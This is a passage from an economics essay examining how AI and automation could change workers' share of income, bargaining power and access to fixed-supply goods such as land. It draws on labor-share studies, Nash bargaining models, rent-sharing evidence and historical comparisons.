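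So the money went to profits, and the way the bureau estimates plumbers' pay does not explain the recent fall in labor's share. Depreciation alone might have grown faster than prices, since the bureau combines it with other costs, but it cannot explain the rise in profits because the bureau subtracts depreciation before measuring them. Intangibles could still explain part of the rise, because a software company's profits include the return on software it wrote years ago.

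### Why labor's share fell

The cause matters for whether workers can expect to gain, because Caselli and Manning's optimistic result depends on competition between firms.

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), by Karabarbounis and Neiman, makes the best-known case that technology lowered labor's share. They found that labor's share of corporate income fell by about 5 percentage points worldwide between 1975 and 2012, and that it trended downward in 42 of the 59 countries with enough data. They attribute roughly half of the decline to cheaper investment goods, especially computers, which led firms to use more capital and less labor. Cheaper capital lowers labor's share only if a 1 percent fall in its relative cost increases the ratio of capital to labor by more than 1 percent. They estimate an increase of about 1.25 percent. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), Oberfield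 and Raval used data on individual US factories and estimated only 0.5 to 0.7 percent for manufacturing. With values that low, cheaper capital would have raised labor's share there. Technology could still have lowered labor's share by taking over tasks directly, as in Korinek and Suh's model, but then the falling price of computers is not enough to explain the decline.

Other researchers attribute the fall in labor's share to dominant firms. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found that labor's share had changed little in the typical US firm, but sales had moved toward large, very productive firms that spend a small part of their revenue on pay. If one firm pays workers 70 percent of its income and an equally large firm pays 40 percent, the average is 55 percent. If the second firm then grows to four fifths of the market, the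 average falls to 46 percent, even though neither firm has changed the share it pays.

This might be competition working well, with better firms winning customers. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger are more worried. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), they estimate that the average US firm's prices rose from 21 percent above marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) in 1980 to 61 percent above it in 2016. In *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (2018), James Traina objected that their estimate leaves out much of what firms spend on marketing and management. When he included that spending, he found a far smaller increase. The dispute matters for the optimistic case because even a small rise in mark-ups could cancel the wage gain in the running example.

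Elsby and colleagues' leading explanation for the fall in labor's share is trade. Labor's share fell most in the industries most exposed to imports, and they calculated that this exposure could account for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points that the payroll share lost over 25 years. American firms had moved the labor-intensive parts of their production abroad. The calculation rests on a correlation across industries, so it might also capture automation in factories that faced foreign competition. Elsby and colleagues found the evidence on declining unions inconclusive, but Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers later argued that workers' weaker bargaining position was the main cause.

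We cannot add these estimates together. Technology explains half of the decline in one study, trade explains most of it in another, and accounting explains all of it in a third. But the studies cover different periods and countries, and they measure the decline differently. The explanations also overlap, because a firm can more credibly threaten to automate a factory or move it abroad when its workers have no union.

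In its April 2017 *World Economic Outlook*, the International Monetary Fund estimated that labor's share in advanced economies was almost 4 percentage points lower than in 1970, and attributed about half of the decline to technology. *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share* (Gutiérrez and Piton, 2020) questions whether there was a general decline, because corporate statistics outside the United States often include many self-employed people and a lot of housing. After correcting for this, Gutiérrez and Piton found that labor's share had been stable in all the major advanced economies except the United States and Canada. German and French firms can buy the same computers as American ones, so the difference between countries counts against any explanation that relies on technology alone. It also suggests that national institutions or market structure can affect how much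 of the gain from technology reaches workers.

### How much is due to AI so far?

Judging by when labor's share fell, AI probably caused little of the decline. The bureau's indexes imply that the share averaged about 54.5 percent in 2024, so more than 9 of the roughly 11 points lost since early 2000 were lost before 2025. Productivity growth has not been unusual either. It has averaged 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947.

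Daco thinks the recent productivity gains largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of conventional automation, capital spending and more cautious hiring after firms overhired during the pandemic recovery. In his view, AI has so far mainly concentrated gains in fewer firms. Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, whom Phillips quotes, finds that the return on capital in nonfinancial corporations moved to a higher level after the pandemic. The timing fits Daco's account. A higher cost of capital would also leave less for wages, although Feroli's measure cannot separate that cost from extra profit from market power.

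Reuters reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr also sees "relatively little displacement" of workers so far and some evidence that AI is adding jobs. But he sees signs that it is replacing labor in some sectors, particularly younger and less experienced workers. AI could seriously affect a few occupations or age groups without visibly changing the national labor share.

What happens next may depend on competition between AI companies. If they compete hard, Barr expects AI could become cheap and available to everyone, as the internet did. If a few companies dominate, more income would flow to their owners. Daco compares the situation to the 1990s, when a handful of technology firms gained first and wages followed once cheaper software spread through the economy. He doesn't assume AI will follow the same schedule, and he sees no reason for labor's share to stop falling at 50 percent.

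### The Engels' pause

The most famous case of wages lagging behind a technological revolution is early industrial Britain. Friedrich Engels described the misery of English factory workers in 1845, and the economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him in *Engels' Pause* (2009). Allen's estimates divide the Industrial Revolution and its aftermath into two very different halves:

| | 1780–1840 | 1840–1900 | Both periods |
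|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +46% | +90% | +177% |
| Real wage | +12% | +123% | +150% |

From 1780 to 1840, the real wage grew by about 0.2 percent a year, while the rate of profit doubled and profits took a larger share of national income at the expense of both workers and landowners. After 1840, wages grew faster than output per worker. If they grew steadily, they matched the 46 percent rise in output per worker of 1780–1840 only around 1860, 20 years late. By 1900, the real wage had still grown less than output per worker since 1780.

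Allen argues that the pause occurred because Britain had too little capital to quickly provide the machinery, factories and urban housing that the new technology needed. Because capital was scarce, it earned high profits, which its owners reinvested until there was enough capital for wages to rise. A similar process occurs in Berg and colleagues' simulations. Allen's account also implies that inequality helped fund the later growth, though workers in the 1820s could not benefit much from it.

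In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Stevenson emphasizes that the typical person born as the new technology was taking off had finished working before it improved life for people like them. Wage data also miss some of the harm. Life expectancy in England and Wales broadly stagnated until the 1870s. Death rates were exceptionally high in industrial cities with coal smoke and poor sanitation, so a worker who moved to Manchester for a higher wage may have died years earlier as a result.

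Historians have argued for decades about the size of the wage gains. Lindert and Williamson's *English Workers' Living Standards during the Industrial Revolution* (1983) estimated that manual workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) estimated that working-class living standards rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark then calculated larger gains using different wages and prices, and Allen defended the pessimistic view. Much of the disagreement is about what workers paid for food, clothing and rent. Historians also disagree about what caused the pause in wage growth. Jeffrey Williamson blamed the long wars with France for diverting savings from investment. If he is right, the pause might have been shorter had Britain industrialized in peacetime.

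Nicholas Crafts raises a more basic challenge in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022). He accepts that the purchasing power of wages grew more slowly than output per worker, but when he adjusts wages for the price of what the economy produced, they keep up with productivity reasonably well, and labor's share of income changes little. On this reading, workers' purchasing power lagged because the things they bought became more expensive relative to the things Britain made, not because capital owners took a larger share of income. Crafts also finds that productivity growth was modest, so he doubts that the period is a good example of rapid labor-saving technology.

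Allen and Crafts therefore disagree about who got the money, though both think workers waited a long time for a substantial improvement. If Crafts is right, a stable labor share would not have protected them from the pause. Cheap machine-made cloth is of limited help to a family that spends most of its wages on bread and rent.

The recovery after 1840 also does not show that wages will always catch up. Britain's new factories, railways and mines needed millions of workers, so building more of them made labor scarcer. Parliament also extended the vote to many working men in those decades. After full automation, as in Korinek and Suh's model, adding machines would no longer make workers scarce.

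## How does being replaceable change what workers can bargain for?

Caselli and Manning's case for rising wages assumes that firms pay workers what their work adds. In practice, both sides lose something when a worker leaves, because the firm has to find someone else and the worker has to find another job. That leaves a range of wages that both would accept. Where the wage falls in that range depends on each side's alternatives, and AI improves the firm's.

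### The Nash wage bargain

Suppose a worker produces output worth p a day. Without an agreement, she gets b from another job or a benefit, and the firm gets nothing. At a wage of w, she gains w − b from the agreement and the firm gains p − w.

The usual way to predict the wage goes back to the mathematician John Nash. It picks the wage that maximizes the product of the two gains, each raised to a power that represents that side's bargaining strength:

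(w − b)^β × (p − w)^(1 − β)

The worker's bargaining weight, β, lies between 0 and 1. It covers whatever affects the split apart from the two outside options, such as patience or a union's backing. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives:

β ÷ (w − b) = (1 − β) ÷ (p − w)

and solving for the wage gives:

w = βp + (1 − β)b

The worker's wage is her outside option, b, plus a fraction β of the surplus, p − b, where p is the value of what she produces. If p = 100, b = 30 and β = 0.4, the surplus is 70 and she gets 28 of it, for a wage of 58. The firm keeps the other 42. It pays her more than 30 because it would lose that 42 if she refused the job.

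### When a machine can do the same job

Now suppose a machine that costs m a day can produce the same output. If the talks fail, the firm runs the machine and earns p − m. Its gain from hiring the worker is therefore only (p − w) − (p − m), or m − w. The value of her output has cancelled out, and the wage becomes:

w = βm + (1 − β)b

With m = 50, the wage is 38. The firm's profit rises from 42 to 62, although it has not bought a machine. (This holds only if m is below p, since a firm would not run a machine that costs more than it produces.)

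If output in the running example rose 20-fold to 2,000 a day, the worker would earn 818 without the machine. If the machine were available and still cost 50, she would earn 38. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites the view of economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson that productivity gains spread widely only if they raise what an additional worker adds and if workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share. Here the worker's bargaining weight is still 0.4, but it now applies to a surplus of 20 instead of 70.

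She may still consume more than before. If automation in other industries halves the price of everything she buys, her new wage of 38 buys what 76 used to buy, 31 percent more than her old wage of 58 bought. (The goods have to come from other industries because a lower price for her own firm's product would also lower p.) Her leverage has fallen much more than her wage, since her refusal now costs the firm 12 a day instead of 42.

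| Machine's cost | Wage | What it buys once prices halve, in old money | Firm's loss if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 58 | 116 | 42 |
| 50 | 38 | 76 | 12 |
| 40 | 34 | 68 | 6 |
| 35 | 32 | 64 | 3 |
| 31 | 30.4 | 60.8 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |

At m = 30 she has no leverage over the firm, yet her wage buys slightly more than it did before the machine existed. If m falls below 30, they have nothing to bargain over and she leaves, because the firm will not pay more than the machine costs and she will not work for less than 30.

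The wage of 38 applies if the firm can run the machine while the talks are stalled. In another standard model, the two sides take turns making offers, and the firm can get the machine only by ending the talks for good. The machine then affects her wage only if it is a better deal for the firm than paying her 58. If it is, the worker has to concede just enough to match it, and she earns 50. Software that a firm can rent by the hour is closer to the first case, and an automated crane is closer to the second. The wage is 30 in both models once the machine costs 30.

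### What happens to the outside option

In the table, the worker stays ahead of her old standard of living only because b remains at 30 while prices halve. *Rent Sharing and Inclusive Growth* (Bell, Bukowski and Machin, 2019) explains that a worker's outside option depends on what other firms pay and how hard it is to find a job. Other firms can buy the machine too, so b may not stay at 30.

Suppose her outside option, b, was 30 because she had an even chance of finding another job at 58 and would otherwise have earned 2 from odd jobs. If every employer can now buy the machine for 50, the other job also pays less. That reduces her outside option, which lowers her wage again. Her wage eventually settles at about 29 and her outside option at about 16. With prices halved, that wage buys what about 59 did before, so the cheaper goods barely make up for the lower wage.

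Her chance of finding another job may change as well. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points when AI costs 70 percent of the human wage, and by 9.2 points when it costs the same as a person, because firms then have less reason to expand. Cheaper AI can therefore leave more people employed, even though it lowers the wage a given worker can negotiate. The number of people who lose work in the simulation depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall.

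Lower wages also slow replacement. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms save less by automating as wages fall toward the cost of AI, and eventually they stop. But the workers who keep their jobs then earn little more than the AI would cost, and their spending collapses. A country's employment figures could therefore stay steady even after wages and spending have fallen this far.

Few people have exactly the same capabilities as an AI, though. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a worker who does is worth exactly the cost of one machine, but a worker who is weaker than the AI in one capability can earn more than that by being stronger in another. In one simulation, AI becomes more competent while people keep an advantage in coordination. People whose strength is coordination move into teams of AI systems, and firms keep paying them more than their outside option, while people whose strength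 was production leave employment. Both groups' wages fall as this happens.

### A threat that firms need not carry out

Search-and-matching models apply the same logic to a whole economy. In these models, firms need time and money to fill jobs, and workers need time to find them. A firm and a worker who have found each other would therefore lose something by starting again, and they bargain over that loss.

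*Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020) adds robots to such a model. Each quarter, a firm with an unfilled job learns the cost of automating that job. If the cost is low enough, the firm installs a robot and withdraws the vacancy. Otherwise it looks for a worker and, if it finds one, they set the wage by Nash bargaining. If they cannot agree, the firm still has the vacancy and may automate it later. Better robots make the vacancy more valuable, which strengthens the firm's bargaining position against workers whom no robot has replaced.

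The option to automate also encourages firms to create jobs, because a firm that cannot fill a job can automate it instead. In the estimated model, automation therefore holds down wages while raising employment. In Fofanah's simulation, AI workers raise unemployment. One difference is that Fofanah's firms dismiss people, while Leduc and Liu's automate only vacancies. Leduc and Liu tried a version in which firms automate occupied jobs, but it fit US data much worse. Those data end in 2018, though, before firms could buy AI systems that do general office work.

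Leduc and Liu fitted the model to quarterly US data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 on. In the data, the ratio of vacancies to unemployment varied about 40 times as much as real wages. Their model reproduces this, but without automation the figure is only about 9. This is because automation becomes more attractive in a boom, which limits wage growth when scarce labor would otherwise push wages up. Halving workers' bargaining weight in a model without automation does not have the same effect, so the threat of automation does more than weaken workers' bargaining power in general.

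In the San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), the same two economists estimate that labor's share would have been about 59.5 percent at the end of 2018, instead of about 56, if automation had stayed at its long-run average. That difference of about 3.5 points is half of the decline since 2000. The estimate is weak because the model uses no data on robots. It infers automation from wages, productivity and hiring, so anything else that held wages down while productivity grew could look like automation. Leduc and Liu's 2020 paper also limits the model's implications to changes in labor's share over the business cycle, not its long-run trend.

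Using US survey data and an index of how easily machines could do each job, Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, finds lower wages in more automatable occupations, even where firms have not adopted the technology. The effect is larger where unions are stronger. This fits the idea that the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining position, because workers who have negotiated more than they could get elsewhere have more to lose. But automatable jobs may also be easier to move abroad, and comparing wages across occupations cannot fully separate the effect of that threat from the effect of automation.

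### When employers set the wage

Many employers do not negotiate. They post a wage, and people take it or leave it. An employer has **monopsony** power if it can lower that wage without losing all its workers, perhaps because other jobs are far away or hard to find. The important number is the elasticity of labor supply to the firm, ε, which is the percentage of its workforce that a firm loses when it cuts pay by 1 percent. The most profitable wage is:

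w = p × ε ÷ (1 + ε)

If ε is 4 and p is 100, the firm pays 80. If workers are so reluctant to leave that ε is 1, it pays 50. Workers who would never quit benefit from colleagues who would, because the firm pays everyone the same wage.

If the firm can do any of these jobs with a machine for 50, an extra worker saves it only 50, and with ε at 4 the wage falls to 40. If automation elsewhere also makes people afraid to quit, and ε falls to 2, the wage drops to about 33. The machine also limits how much a minimum wage can help. Without the machine, a minimum wage could raise pay from 80 to nearly 100 and the firm would still profit from every worker, but with it, any minimum above 50 would lead the firm to replace them.

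There is little evidence on how large this effect is. Byambasuren writes that little is known about how automation affects employers' power in the labor market, and is studying whether the threat of industrial robots widens the gap between the value German factory workers add and what they earn.

### Have workers already lost bargaining power?

Phillips describes labor's bargaining position as much worse than during the pandemic, when employers struggled to find workers. But a falling labor share is weak evidence of lost bargaining power by itself, because many other things can lower it. Comparing similar workers at different employers is more informative. In a perfectly competitive labor market, an accountant would earn the same at a very profitable firm as at a struggling one. If she earns more at the profitable firm, the difference is partly a **labor rent**, meaning pay above what a competitive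 market would give her.

Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, estimate these rents for the United States. They compare workers of similar education, background and occupation and measure how much more people earn if they belong to a union, work for a large firm or work in a high-paying industry. They count half of each premium as rent. By this measure, rents fell from 12 percent of net value added in nonfinancial corporations in the early 1980s to 6 percent in the 2010s, more than enough to account for the decline in labor's share in that sector.

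The individual parts of the estimate all declined. Private-sector union membership fell from about a third of workers in the 1950s to 6 percent in 2019. The union wage premium fell from about 23 percent in 1982 to 16 percent in 2019, and the premium for working at a large firm shrank by about a third. Across 51 industries, labor's share fell more and profitability rose more where labor rents fell more. Declining rents predicted these changes better than the concentration of sales in a few firms did.

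This bears on the dispute over rising mark-ups. In *Declining worker power versus rising monopoly power*, Stansbury and Summers argue that the usual measures of mark-ups cannot distinguish a firm that charges customers more from one that pays workers less. Suppose a firm has sales of $100 and costs of $80, including $10 of labor rents, so its sales are 25 percent above its costs. If it stops paying the rents, its sales are 43 percent above its costs, even with unchanged prices. They also argue that weaker workers can explain why US unemployment fell so low before 2020 without setting off inflation, whereas they would expect stronger monopolies to have no such effect or the opposite one.

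Stansbury and Summers put most of the blame on weaker labor law, pressure from shareholders and outsourcing. They give technology and trade a smaller role because union membership fell at similar rates in industries with very different exposure to both, and fell faster in the United States than in most other rich countries. If they are right, stronger unions could win back some of what workers lost. But the same union strength raises wages less once members are replaceable. In the earlier example, doubling β from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the wage from 58 to 86 when there is no machine, from 38 to 46 when a machine costs 50, and not at all when it costs 30.

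In a reply published alongside Stansbury and Summers's paper, Steven Davis accepts that rents fell for the average worker but doubts that the money went to capital. Stansbury and Summers give every worker equal weight, but executives and financiers, whose rents probably rose, receive a large and growing share of all pay. The survey they rely on also misses much of this income, because it caps the highest reported earnings and many people do not answer. In one part of the survey, the share with no usable answer about earnings rose from 18 percent in 1987 to 43 percent in 2015. Some of the lost rents may therefore have moved from ordinary workers to their bosses.

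Davis also sees a larger role for technology. Factory production jobs, which had high union membership, shrank from 16.3 percent of nonfarm employment in 1977 to 6 percent in 2016. He calculates that this alone could explain 17 to 25 percent of the fall in private-sector union membership. He adds that some firms that could not see how hard people worked used to pay extra, so that workers would have a well-paid job to lose if they slacked off. Cameras and tracking software make that extra pay less necessary. AI could extend such monitoring to office work, which would lower pay even in jobs that AI cannot do.

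Christina Patterson suggests that workers' rents may have fallen largely because low-skilled workers moved to firms that have none to share. Tax data show that pay differences between firms, after adjusting for who works in them, barely narrowed between 1980 and 2013. The janitors who clean Apple's offices, for example, may work for a contractor with thin profits, so more bargaining power over that contractor would not get them much.

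### How much profit firms share

Economists also estimate directly how much pay rises when a firm's profits do. The usual equation comes from the same Nash bargain, with p − w written as profit per worker:

w = b + (β ÷ (1 − β)) × profit per worker

In the example without a machine, 30 + (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 42 gives the wage of 58.

Bell and colleagues followed the 300 largest companies on the London stock market from 1983 to 2016, a group that included 843 firms in all as companies entered and left. Until 2000, a 10 percent rise in profit per employee eventually raised average pay by about 0.43 percent. After 2000, it raised pay by only 0.12 percent. Firms with larger market shares had passed more of their profit gains on to workers than other firms had, and the amount they passed on fell more. The companies' accounts cover staff worldwide, so a shift toward foreign workers might have distorted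 the result, but they found the same decline in data on manufacturing within the UK.

Higher pay also reduces profit, which can make firms appear to share less with workers than they do. *The Decline in Rent Sharing* (Bell, Bukowski and Machin, 2024) addresses this by using jumps in a company's share price when it patents something, which signal new profits that did not come from changes in pay. It again finds that firms passed on significantly less to workers after 2000. According to *The end of rent sharing in the UK* (2026), a blog post on the study, the estimated effect of profits on pay fell from about 7 percent to less than 1 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

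The decline extends beyond Britain:

| Firms or industries | Earlier effect on pay of 10% more profit per worker | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Large UK companies | 0.43% (1983–2000) | 0.12% (2001–2016) |
| US manufacturing | about 0.5% (1964–1985) | about 0 (1986–2005) |
| About 102,500 European firms | 0.89% (2000–2008) | 0.43% (2009–2016) |

The US figures come from an earlier study by Brian Bell and John Van Reenen, and the European ones from *Rent Sharing in Europe* by Bukowski, Machin and Soskice. Profits and pay can also rise together because a growing firm with monopsony power has to pay more to attract staff. When Bukowski and colleagues remove this part of the link, the effect falls from 0.57 percent to 0.35 percent, so workers' weaker bargaining power accounts for about half of the European decline. The margins of error are wide, so even this estimate is uncertain.

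None of these studies can distinguish a fall in β from an improvement in employers' alternatives. In the example with a machine at 50, the worker earns 8 more than her outside option and the firm makes a profit of 62. An economist who did not know about the machine would calculate from those numbers that β was about 0.11, when it is still 0.4. The US decline came far too early for AI to have caused it, but offshoring or weaker unions would produce the same pattern.

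Pay kept rising through all this. Stansbury and Summers found in earlier work that, across the US economy, faster productivity growth still goes with faster pay growth, almost one for one. The two findings are compatible if workers' raises came mainly from their outside option. A firm that shares none of its profits still has to match what other firms offer, and those offers rise with productivity as long as other firms need workers. On this reading, workers lost much of their share of the surplus over the past few decades but kept a rising outside option. AI that could do most jobs would threaten the outside option as well.

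### Strikes when production can continue

If 1,000 workers like the one in the example go on strike and nothing can replace them, the firm loses 42,000 in profit a day. If machines can replace them immediately at 50 each, the firm loses only 12,000 a day and still makes 50,000, so it can hold out much longer than the strikers, who have given up their wages.

Partial automation can instead increase the bargaining power of the workers who remain. Suppose a firm automates 990 of its 1,000 jobs but cannot ship its product without the other ten workers. A walkout by those ten stops as much output as a walkout by all 1,000 once did, so each of them has 100 times the leverage. The firm also has 100 times as much reason to automate each remaining job.

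In the big labor disputes of 2023 and 2024, employers still needed the strikers. About 11,500 Hollywood writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023, and production halted because AI could draft scenes but could not run a television series. Their contract let studios use AI but barred them from treating its output as a writer's work or forcing writers to use it. Film and television actors struck for 118 days that year and won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of themselves. In the wage formula, clauses like these raise m rather than β because they make replacement more expensive.

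Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and won a raise of about 62 percent over six years. They settled the terms for automation the following January, in a deal that protects existing jobs but lets ports adopt new technology. Automated cranes already existed, but no port could install them in a week. Strikers' leverage depends on how quickly employers can replace them, and employers can deploy software much faster than they can install cranes.

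Contract clauses expire, so a union has to win them again when the machines are better. They also bind only the employers who sign them. If a new studio makes popular shows with AI and no writers, the established studios lose customers, and their writers have less to bargain over even if those studios keep their promises.

Unions and employers were still in dispute over AI in 2026. *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) reports that members of the New York Times Guild rallied in May for stronger AI protections and for raises that keep up with the cost of living. *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026) reports that a union of nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University accused the university in October of "passive automation", complaining that AI is shrinking the workforce without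 mass layoffs. Both articles appeared in outlets sympathetic to labor, and they are better evidence of what unions fear than of how AI has affected pay.

A union has difficulty resisting an employer that shrinks its staff by leaving vacancies unfilled, as firms do in Leduc and Liu's model, because there is no layoff to strike over. Suppose a union starts with 4,000 members, 5 percent of those remaining leave each year, and the employer replaces none of them. After ten years, the union has about 2,400 members.

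## Which goods stay scarce when machines make the rest cheap, and who can afford them?

The doubled wage in the running example buys twice as many **reproducible goods**, whose supply can grow with more machines, energy and materials. But it does not buy twice as much of a **fixed-supply good**, one whose quantity can hardly grow at any price, such as land within walking distance of a city center. How much of such a good a person gets depends on her share of total income, and workers' share has fallen by nine tenths.

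### Dividing a fixed supply

Suppose a city has H hectares of residential land and everyone spends the same fraction of income, α, on renting it. If total income is Y, people spend αY on land, so the rent per hectare is:

p = αY ÷ H

A person who receives a share s of total income spends αsY on land, which gets her:

αsY ÷ p = sH

The amount of land people can rent depends on their share of the city's income, not on its total income. If the city becomes 20 times as rich, rents rise 20-fold, and someone with 1 percent of the income still has 1 percent of the land. In a city of 1,000 hectares, workers as a group live on 600 hectares if they receive 60 percent of income, and on 60 if they receive 6 percent.

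To weigh this loss against the gain in other goods, we can multiply the two changes together, each raised to the power of its share of the budget. If land takes 30 percent of every budget, then:

workers' consumption = 2^0.7 × 0.1^0.3 = 0.1 × 20^0.7 ≈ 0.81

The wage has doubled in terms of reproducible goods, but the 20-fold rise in rents has made the cost of living about 2.5 times as high, so the wage buys about 19 percent less overall. Output of reproducible goods would have to rise about 27-fold for workers to break even.

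The result depends heavily on how much of the budget goes to fixed-supply goods:

| Share of budget spent on fixed-supply goods | Change in workers' consumption | Rise in output needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +72% | 11-fold |
| 10% | +48% | 13-fold |
| 20% | +10% | 18-fold |
| 30% | −19% | 27-fold |
| 40% | −40% | 46-fold |

Workers gain as long as that share is below about 23 percent, and they do better if they own land. A worker who owns her home outright and stays in it can spend her doubled wage on everything else, although her children will face the higher price of land when they move out.

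These figures assume that people spend a constant fraction of income on land, which happens when the elasticity of substitution between land and other goods is exactly 1. If other goods are a poor substitute for land, the elasticity is lower, and land takes up more of the budget as everything else gets cheaper. A family that needs another bedroom gets little help from a third television. If everyone has the same tastes, workers still end up with twice the reproducible goods and a tenth of the land, but the extra goods make up for less of the lost land. Starting again from a budget share of 30 percent:

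| Elasticity of substitution | Share of all income spent on land afterward | Change in workers' consumption | Rise in output needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | +18% | 17-fold |
| 1 | 30% | −19% | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 90% | −70% | No rise is enough |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of reproducible goods would leave workers with a third of their old consumption. They could consume more than before only if labor's share of income stayed above 18 percent.

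### When machines need the land too

Production also needs land, which leads to a more pessimistic argument about wages themselves. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, describe an economy in which machines can do the same work as people. An extra machine raises output but lowers the wage, because there is now more labor, human and machine, for each unit of the other input, such as land. They prove that the lower wage reduces the earnings of existing workers and machines by exactly as much as the owners of the other input gain.

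If the other input is ordinary capital, firms can eventually build enough of it to restore the wage. If the other input is land, its supply is fixed, so it eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and landowners take the gains.

How far wages fall depends on land's share of total income. Suppose an economy uses only labor and land, land always receives 5 percent of income, and machines make the effective workforce 100 times as large. Output and land rents both rise 79-fold, and the wage falls by 21 percent. A 26 percent rise in general productivity would restore it. If land receives 30 percent of income, the wage falls by 75 percent, and productivity would have to quadruple to restore it.

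Such high rents would probably lead inventors to look for ways to use less land. When land is hard to replace, its share of income grows as it becomes scarcer, so inventions that save land become more profitable. Korinek and Stiglitz find that in the long run all technological progress goes into using land better, and the pace of that progress determines how fast the economy can grow.

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider a more speculative future in which AI systems own resources and act for themselves. At first, these systems mostly need things that people have little use for, such as silicon, and people benefit from trading with them. As the systems multiply, they compete with people for land and energy and can pay more. The human population might then shrink without anyone starving, because many people would decide they couldn't afford enough space and education for their children. People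 who still owned land or energy rights could keep using them however high prices rose, but they would be tempted to sell, so Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that restricting such sales may be necessary.

This kind of competition can occur even if AI systems own nothing. If the owner of a data center will pay more for electricity than a household can, the household's bill goes up.

### How much income goes to natural resources?

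Natural resources currently account for a small share of the world's income. In *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc (2024) add up the income from fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. The total is less than 5 percent of world income, and was about 3 percent in 2019. The share has shown no trend since 1970, although the world's population has roughly doubled.

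It could still rise if the rest of the economy grew much larger. Eden and Kuruc use a standard formula:

resources' share ÷ share of all other inputs = constant × (quantity of resources ÷ quantity of other inputs)^ρ

When the elasticity of substitution is 1, the exponent ρ is zero and resources' share of income never changes. When the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1. In that case, if resources start with 5 percent of income and other inputs grow 20-fold, resources' share rises to 51 percent.

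Since 1970, labor and capital have grown much faster than the use of land, timber, fresh water and fossil fuels, yet the resource share has stayed flat. If technology made all inputs more productive at the same rate, the formula implies a reassuring elasticity close to 1. But if inventors instead got especially good at saving energy and land, the share could have stayed flat even though resources are hard to replace. Eden and Kuruc also limit their conclusion to population sizes near those the world has already seen, and a machine workforce 100 times the size of today's human one would be far outside that range.

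### Will the rich bid for ordinary houses?

Eden and Kuruc's figure leaves out urban land, which matters much more to most households than timber or copper. In recent surveys by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American households spend about a third of their budgets on housing. Much of that pays for things that aren't in fixed supply, but if all of it did, it would be more than enough to make workers lose in the running example. The housing total includes utilities, furniture and household supplies. Shelter alone is about a fifth of the budget, and part of that pays for the building, which robots could presumably put up more cheaply. If land accounts for half the cost of shelter, it takes up about 10 percent of the average budget, and workers' consumption in the example rises by almost half. Renters in expensive cities, where land makes up more of the cost of a home, would do worse.

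The calculation also assumes that rich people will spend the same fraction of their income on ordinary residential land as everyone else. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, written with Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell argues that they won't. The very rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but they will have no interest in the million or so single-family homes around Kansas City. Land is also abundant. The price of the median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value usually comes from the building or from being near other people, and Trammell expects both to matter less in future.

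The share of income that owners of capital spend on ordinary residential land could make a large difference to workers. Suppose workers still spend 30 percent of their income on such land, and their wage still buys twice as many reproducible goods. Workers then break even if owners spend about 14 percent of their income on it, and keep all the land they had if owners spend only about 1.3 percent.

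But there are many people between an ordinary worker and a billionaire. A dentist with a good stock portfolio may want a house near the center or in a better school district, and can outbid a family that lives on wages. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a city where people who live on rents and dividends take the desirable central locations, while workers move to the edge and commute longer. Trammell also accepts that land could become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories eventually cover much of the world, though he thinks this may be a long way off.

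If Trammell is right about ordinary houses, workers who rent will be better off, but those who own a home will miss out on most of the gains from AI. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, who own only 1 percent of the publicly traded stock held by households. The richest tenth own 93 percent. A family with a modest house has somewhere to live, but may not have enough wealth to buy other things that become scarce.

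### Human presence as a scarce good

Human presence is a scarce good that every person can supply. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects spending to move toward what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for having a human do the work. He includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and hospitality staff, as well as artists and craftspeople. These fields already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

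Imas's argument rests partly on **Baumol's cost disease**, the tendency of services to become more expensive when productivity grows faster in other industries. A barber gives about as many haircuts a day as barbers did two generations ago. If shirt factories become twice as productive and double their workers' pay, barbershops must also pay more or lose their barbers. The price of a haircut then doubles, while the price of a shirt stays the same. Imas thinks these higher prices would keep people employed, because the industries that resist automation would take a growing share of spending.

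In Baumol's account, barbers' wages rise because barbers could otherwise take factory jobs. A fully automated factory has no jobs to offer them, and the people it used to employ may open barbershops of their own. After full automation, a haircut could still become more expensive relative to a shirt because shirts would be nearly free, but barbers' pay would depend on how much customers wanted to spend on haircuts.

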